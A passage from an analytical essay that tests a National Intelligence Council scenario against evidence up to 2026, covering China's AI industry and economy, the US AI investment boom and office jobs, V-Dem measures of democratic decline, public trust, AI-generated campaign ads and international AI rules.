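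Investors lost a great deal, yet the companies kept innovating. Alibaba, the campaign's most prominent target, had the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025. Some would-be founders who saw what happened to Ma may have chosen safer careers, but companies that were never started are hard to count and do not appear in benchmarks.

Still, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), Mehran Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive AI models, against a handful in the United States. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025 and within a year had nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

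This looks very little like the scenario's inefficient, state-directed system. Gul sees the spread across many companies as a strength, since China would stay near the frontier even if one or two failed. But when chips are scarce, dividing them among dozens of companies leaves fewer for the best one.

### Where the researchers work

In the scenario, leading Chinese scientists and entrepreneurs seek asylum in the West. Many Chinese researchers do work in the United States, but they mostly came to study or take a job, and a growing share stay in China. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth, the share working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Lind notes that most of DeepSeek's engineers trained in China.

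Chinese AI researchers have not returned from the United States in large numbers either. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Those who settled in the United States have mostly stayed, while more of the younger graduates never leave China.

Beijing seems to worry about losing experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The scenario leaves out the possibility that a repressive state could keep its experts from leaving. Travel limits could still harm innovation over time by cutting researchers off from foreign colleagues or discouraging students abroad from returning.

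The scenario also depends on the West letting these people in. Aftergood pointed out in 2021 that American immigration policy worked against this, citing a paper that called the rules for AI students and professionals "often rigid and confusing". The rules have since become stricter. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields, although President Trump later said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September 2025 Trump set a $100,000 fee for new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates the following month. The MacroPolo and Carnegie figures are too early to show the effect of these changes.

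### Is China in the middle-income trap?

In the NIC's scenario, China is in the middle-income trap by 2029. Economists have no agreed test for this, but the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country is a common yardstick. The threshold is set in gross national income (GNI), which is GDP plus net income from abroad. The figures for 2021 and 2023 come from South China Morning Post's *China has yet to join the ‘rich country’ club*, and those for 2024 from The Daily Star's *China on track to reach high-income status in one to two years* (2026). For 2025, China's income comes from Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group* and the threshold from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026).

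| Year | China's GNI per head | High-income threshold | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $12,551 | $12,695 | 1.1% |
| 2023 | $12,597 | $13,845 | 9.0% |
| 2024 | $13,660 | $13,935 | 2.0% |
| 2025 | $14,230 | $14,375 | 1.0% |

China's economy kept growing between 2021 and 2023, but the yuan fell against the dollar, so income measured in dollars barely moved, which looks like a trap. The World Bank also raises the threshold every year for inflation, according to its *Who moves up and why?* (2026). If the yuan had been little more than 1% stronger in the Bank's conversion for 2025, China would have crossed the threshold. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) considers the yuan undervalued by 12–21%, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

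If both figures rise in 2026 and 2027 as fast as they did in 2025, China will miss the threshold by about five dollars in the July 2027 classification and pass it in July 2028. A Chinese government economist quoted in *High-income status seen around corner* (Zhou and Ouyang, 2026) likewise expected China to get there within one to two years. By this measure, the NIC's 2029 marker will probably fail.

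Passing the threshold would not make China rich, since its income per head is roughly a sixth of the American level. To catch up, it has to keep growing quickly, but its growth is slowing, though it has not yet stalled. The economy grew by 5% in 2025 and by 4.6% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s GDP Growth Rebounds to 4.5% in Third Quarter* (2026). The government's growth target for 2026, 4.5–5%, is its lowest in decades, according to AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts*.

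The economic burdens that the NIC listed are real:

- **Debt.** The IMF's broad measure of government debt, which includes much off-budget local borrowing, stood at 126.6% of GDP in 2025. IMF (2026) projections take it to 153.7% by 2030.
- **Ageing.** China had 7.9 million births in 2025, against 14.7 million in 2019, and the population aged 16 to 59 shrank by 6.6 million, according to BOFIT's *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026).
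- **Weak consumption.** Private demand at home remains weak, and investment in property development fell by 20.6% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China’s GDP Grows 4.6% Through September as Investment Falls* (2026).

State direction wastes capital. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2026) attributes weaker productivity, financial risks and excess supply in some industries partly to state-led investment and unwarranted industrial subsidies. BOFIT reported that the IMF puts the cost of China's industrial policy at 4% of GDP, against about 1.5% in the European Union. But the same policy helped build the battery and solar industries that now lead the world. Waste on this scale can lower household incomes without China losing its technological position. Lind made a similar point to Hendrix, noting that the Soviet Union never became a high-income country yet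 was a dangerous rival to the United States for decades.

### Russia

Russia comes closer to the flight of talent described in the scenario. Its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year after the invasion of Ukraine. Many went to nearby countries such as Georgia, Armenia and Kazakhstan rather than to the West, and they were escaping war and conscription as well as repression. Russia has no AI model near the frontier, though sanctions also limit its access to chips. The World Bank still moved Russia into its high-income group in July 2024, partly because military spending had raised its income, so a country can pass the income threshold without a thriving technology sector. The infighting after Putin described in the scenario may be years away, since he began a new six-year term in 2024.

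### Scarce chips or repression?

The NIC's explanation fits China's remaining lag in AI, but export controls are a simpler explanation that fits at least as well. They leave Chinese developers with much less computing power than their American rivals, which would hold them back under any government. Freedom is not enough by itself, since France's Mistral works in a democracy and can buy American chips, yet its models are further behind than China's.

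China's success so far doesn't prove that repression is harmless. Following is easier than leading, because a follower can see which methods have worked, so repression might do most of its damage once China has to find new ideas itself. One piece of evidence against this is GRPO, a training method that scores a model's answers against one another, which DeepSeek published in 2024 and developers around the world adopted. But one influential method doesn't show that China can lead consistently, and many of its senior researchers trained during its freest recent decades.

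The most direct test would compare Chinese and American models trained with equal computing power. If they performed equally well, scarce chips would explain the lag, but if the Chinese models were consistently worse, there would have to be another cause, such as talent, data, management or politics. Companies seldom publish enough to make this comparison, especially about experiments before the final training run.

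A large increase in China's supply of chips, through imports or its own factories, would provide another test. If the gap then closed within a year or two, repression could not have been the main obstacle. If the gap persisted, researchers would need comparisons within China to find out whether politics was to blame. They could check whether fewer start-ups appeared after 2020 in the industries the government punished than in similar ones it spared, and whether scientists in censored fields left the country more often than those in engineering.

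## Has the technology boom strengthened democratic economies and institutions?

The AI boom has made the American economy slightly larger, but the country's democratic institutions weakened sharply during the boom. Worldwide, more countries are losing democratic freedoms than gaining them. These setbacks do not yet refute the scenario, because in it the technology has until about 2031 to develop and its political effects can take longer. However, the scenario has growth leading to better government, and in the United States in 2025 the economy grew while government got worse.

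### How much has AI added to growth?

American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s at its peak. Yet this has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if this investment had stayed on its 2015–22 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 it was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Some of the money goes to the allied countries that make chips and memory.

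Furman estimates that the stock market boom that came with the building has had a larger effect than the building itself, because people whose shares have risen spend more. Together, the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for the building alone. In Furman's simulation, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year if the building stops and the share gains vanish. Furman stresses that this is one of many possible models.

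These estimates are far below a figure Furman made famous. Investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. That figure compares one kind of spending with the total increase in GDP. It does not subtract imports or allow for what the rest of the economy would have done otherwise. Furman said at the time that, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth.

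The bigger difficulty for the scenario is that the NIC's boom comes from higher productivity, which lets a country produce more with the same workers, while Furman's estimates measure extra spending. The economy already had full employment and inflation above the Federal Reserve's target. In those conditions the central bank raises interest rates, which reduces other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

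Productivity is growing at an ordinary pace. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to its average annual growth since the 1940s. In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), up from the 1.4% Newsroom America reported in August for the second quarter. Annual rates exaggerate short swings because they are calculated as if one quarter's pace lasted a year.

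Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They expect large and lasting effects later. For now, demand for data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to raise headline inflation, which tends to make governments unpopular.

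By a rough calculation, little of this gain has reached the government. An extra 0.6% of GDP is about $200 billion a year. The federal government usually collects around 17% of GDP in revenue, so it would receive about $34 billion, or half a percent of what it spends. The boom would have to be much bigger to pay for better public services.

### Missing office jobs

In the scenario, the boom raises incomes for millions, but the clearest change in the American labour market so far is a shortage of new office jobs. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the non-profit RAISE US estimate that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4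 million jobs. The two groups attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring, with few layoffs.

AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree. The timing also suggests that something else started the decline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives a related count, in which employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Employers can hardly have reorganised their offices around it that quickly. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

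*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides better evidence about AI, using monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers kept their jobs. The economists controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so company-wide cutbacks after overhiring can't easily explain the difference. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces tasks instead of assisting with them. The finding concerns a small group of workers, and the records end in September 2025.

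White-collar industries have kept increasing their output with fewer people, and Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, argues that they are driving the rise in national productivity, Axios reported. If he is right, part of the NIC's boom may have started, but in a form that could damage trust. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, fears unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Her group has an interest in the problem, since it exists to retrain workers for an automated economy and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Still, the NIC's scenario does not consider that a productive technology could make voters angrier.

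### The fall in the American democracy score

The most detailed measurements of democracy come from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. V-Dem asks researchers who know a country well, usually five or more per question, to rate specific matters such as how far the government censors the media. A statistical model then combines their ratings, adjusting for differences in how strictly they rate, and gives a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

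The American score fell 24%, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place. According to V-Dem's steering committee, this was about three times the next-largest fall that year and by far the largest American fall since 1789. Of more than 25,000 yearly changes across all countries in the data, only 36 were larger falls. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts only six larger falls since 2000, five after military coups and one after Tunisia's president seized power.

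Most of the damage was to the limits on presidential power. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the executive fell by a third, to its lowest point in over 100 years. Freedom of expression and equality before the law also declined. The overall decline began before President Trump returned to office. Nord and colleagues put the total fall since 2023 at 0.218, which means about 0.04 came in 2024.

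They also report that the United States is not a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. They now class it as an electoral democracy, a country with free and fair elections but weaker checks on its government. The change of label is less informative than the score, because the margin of error is wide enough that the country could still be a liberal democracy, and the steering committee does not officially endorse the classification. Canada and the United Kingdom are also classed as electoral democracies.

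American elections appear to have held up in the 2025 data, but experts rate matters such as electoral fraud only in election years, so the 2025 ratings on these matters still reflect the vote of November 2024. The steering committee points out that this limits how far a score can fall in a single year. The 2026 ratings will be the first to cover a national election under the second Trump administration.

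### Can experts measure a decline?

Some political scientists doubt that expert ratings can track democracy over time. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng used more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become gloomier, perhaps because of the news. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem scholars replied the same year in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that they found no sign of growing pessimism among their raters, and that counts of election results miss subtler ways of weakening a democracy.

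A measure based on election results would have shown almost no change in the United States in 2025, because there was no national election, yet the powers of Congress and the courts can shrink between elections. But V-Dem's experts may share a bias, since many are academics and the administration was in open conflict with leading universities that year. The index's range for the United States, 0.51 to 0.62, reflects disagreement among the raters and would not reveal a bias they all shared. Such a bias could explain part of the fall in the US score, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it.

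Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries out of 100, found an earlier and slower decline. Its score for the United States fell from 94 in 2010 to 83 in 2020, and was 84 for 2024. Freedom House also relies on analysts' judgments, so its finding of a decline is only partly independent evidence. Its scores show that the NIC was writing after a decade of decline, so the NIC's scenario required a recovery from the start.

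### Is democracy spreading elsewhere?

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in autocratization, a sustained decline in democratic institutions, and 18 countries becoming more democratic. A country enters either list only if its score for electoral democracy changes by more than 0.1 in total over several years. The number of declining countries has fallen from a record of 50 in 2021, the year the NIC published its report. This drop is weak evidence of improvement, because some countries, such as Russia and Turkey, left the list only after their rulers had finished dismantling democratic institutions.

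The size of the global decline depends on the averaging method. Democracy is back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, and to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, largely because of India. The steering committee describes the trend more calmly than the report does, noting that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither matches the democratic renaissance in the scenario.

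Of the four large developing countries that turn to democracy in the scenario, only Brazil is moving in that direction.

| Country | V-Dem class for 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Improving after an earlier decline |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Declining since 2009 |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy, possibly a democracy | Declining |
| Nigeria | Electoral democracy, possibly an autocracy | No sustained change |

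An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections but falls short of democracy because those elections are not free and fair enough or its freedoms are too weak. India's score has fallen by 0.309 since its decline began, a larger drop than that of the United States. More than half of the people in democratizing countries live in Brazil.

ODNI also calls a revival in the European Union and the United Kingdom "key to broader success", but V-Dem lists the United Kingdom and seven EU members among the declining countries. It attributes most of the British decline to weaker freedom of expression and of the media.

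Some democracies have recovered, but prosperity played no obvious part. The turning point in Mauritius was the 2024 election. In December of that year, South Korea's president tried to impose martial law. The country is one of the allies that dominate memory chips, but its chip industry did not prevent the crisis, which ended because parliament and the public resisted. South Korea's score improved significantly in 2025.

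### Trust, foreign opinion and AI advertisements

Americans trust their government less than they did when the NIC published its report. The Pew Research Center found in September 2025 that 17% trusted Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 24% in spring 2021. That share is close to the lowest in almost seven decades of polling.

The United States has also lost much of its lead over China in foreign opinion. In ten high-income countries that Pew surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 35% had a favourable view of the United States and 32% of China. A year earlier the figures were 51% and 23%. Opinion of the United States can recover under a new president. These figures also cover only rich countries, whereas the scenario is mostly about how poorer countries see democracies.

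The scenario's democracies use new technology against disinformation, but in the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns and other groups used AI-generated advertisements. They spent $187 million promoting them, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The multiple is so large partly because spending in 2024 was low, at an implied total of about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party placed about 90% of the advertisements.

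The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and more than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Many uses were harmless, such as replacing stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never gave. The spending and missing labels show that campaigns adopted AI faster than they adopted disclosure, but not how many voters believed something false.

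### Have democracies agreed on common AI rules?

Democracies have made joint statements about AI but have no common set of binding standards. The Group of Seven rich democracies issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights in September 2024, though the treaty binds only those that ratify it. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American and British governments refused to sign a declaration on AI that China accepted.

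The United States and the EU have since diverged, with the United States relying mainly on voluntary commitments by companies and the EU on a binding law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). American companies must obey these rules in Europe, so the EU may set a standard for others, but without the joint decision that the NIC described.

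There is a similar split over weapons. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that the United States had wanted a slower process that would end in a nonbinding agreement. In the scenario, common standards come only after the democracies establish their lead in the mid-2030s, so they have time to agree, but at present they want different things.

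### Why would growth restore trust?

Most of this evidence may come too early to count against the scenario. The boom could still be ahead in 2026, and the scenario has trust recovering only after it. Earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, because firms had to reorganise their work first.

Allowing more time does not help with the American democratic decline of 2025, though, because a shortage of money or technology did not cause it. Nord and colleagues describe a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. The scenario does not consider a leader who weakens a rich democracy's institutions from within, or explain why faster growth would stop one. A boom might even help such a leader win re-election.

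The NIC argues that growth pays for better services and that these win trust. This works only if governments spend the money on services, most people share in the gains, and voters give the government credit, all of which the NIC takes for granted. In the United States, it is already doubtful that most people share in the gains, because the richest tenth of households own most of the shares behind the stock market boom.

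American history partly supports the NIC's link between economic growth and public trust. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, trust in the federal government rose from 21% in 1994 to 44% in 2000, during years of strong growth. But it had fallen from 77% to about 62% between 1964 and 1968, when the economy grew even faster but the country was divided over Vietnam and civil rights. Growth seems able to raise trust when a country isn't deeply divided over other issues.

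Party loyalty is now a further obstacle. Between Pew's surveys of 2024 and 2025, trust in the federal government fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. The White House had changed parties, and public services can't have become so much worse for one group and better for the other within about a year. If people judge the government mainly by who runs it, better services will win over only part of the public, and the next election may reverse the gain.
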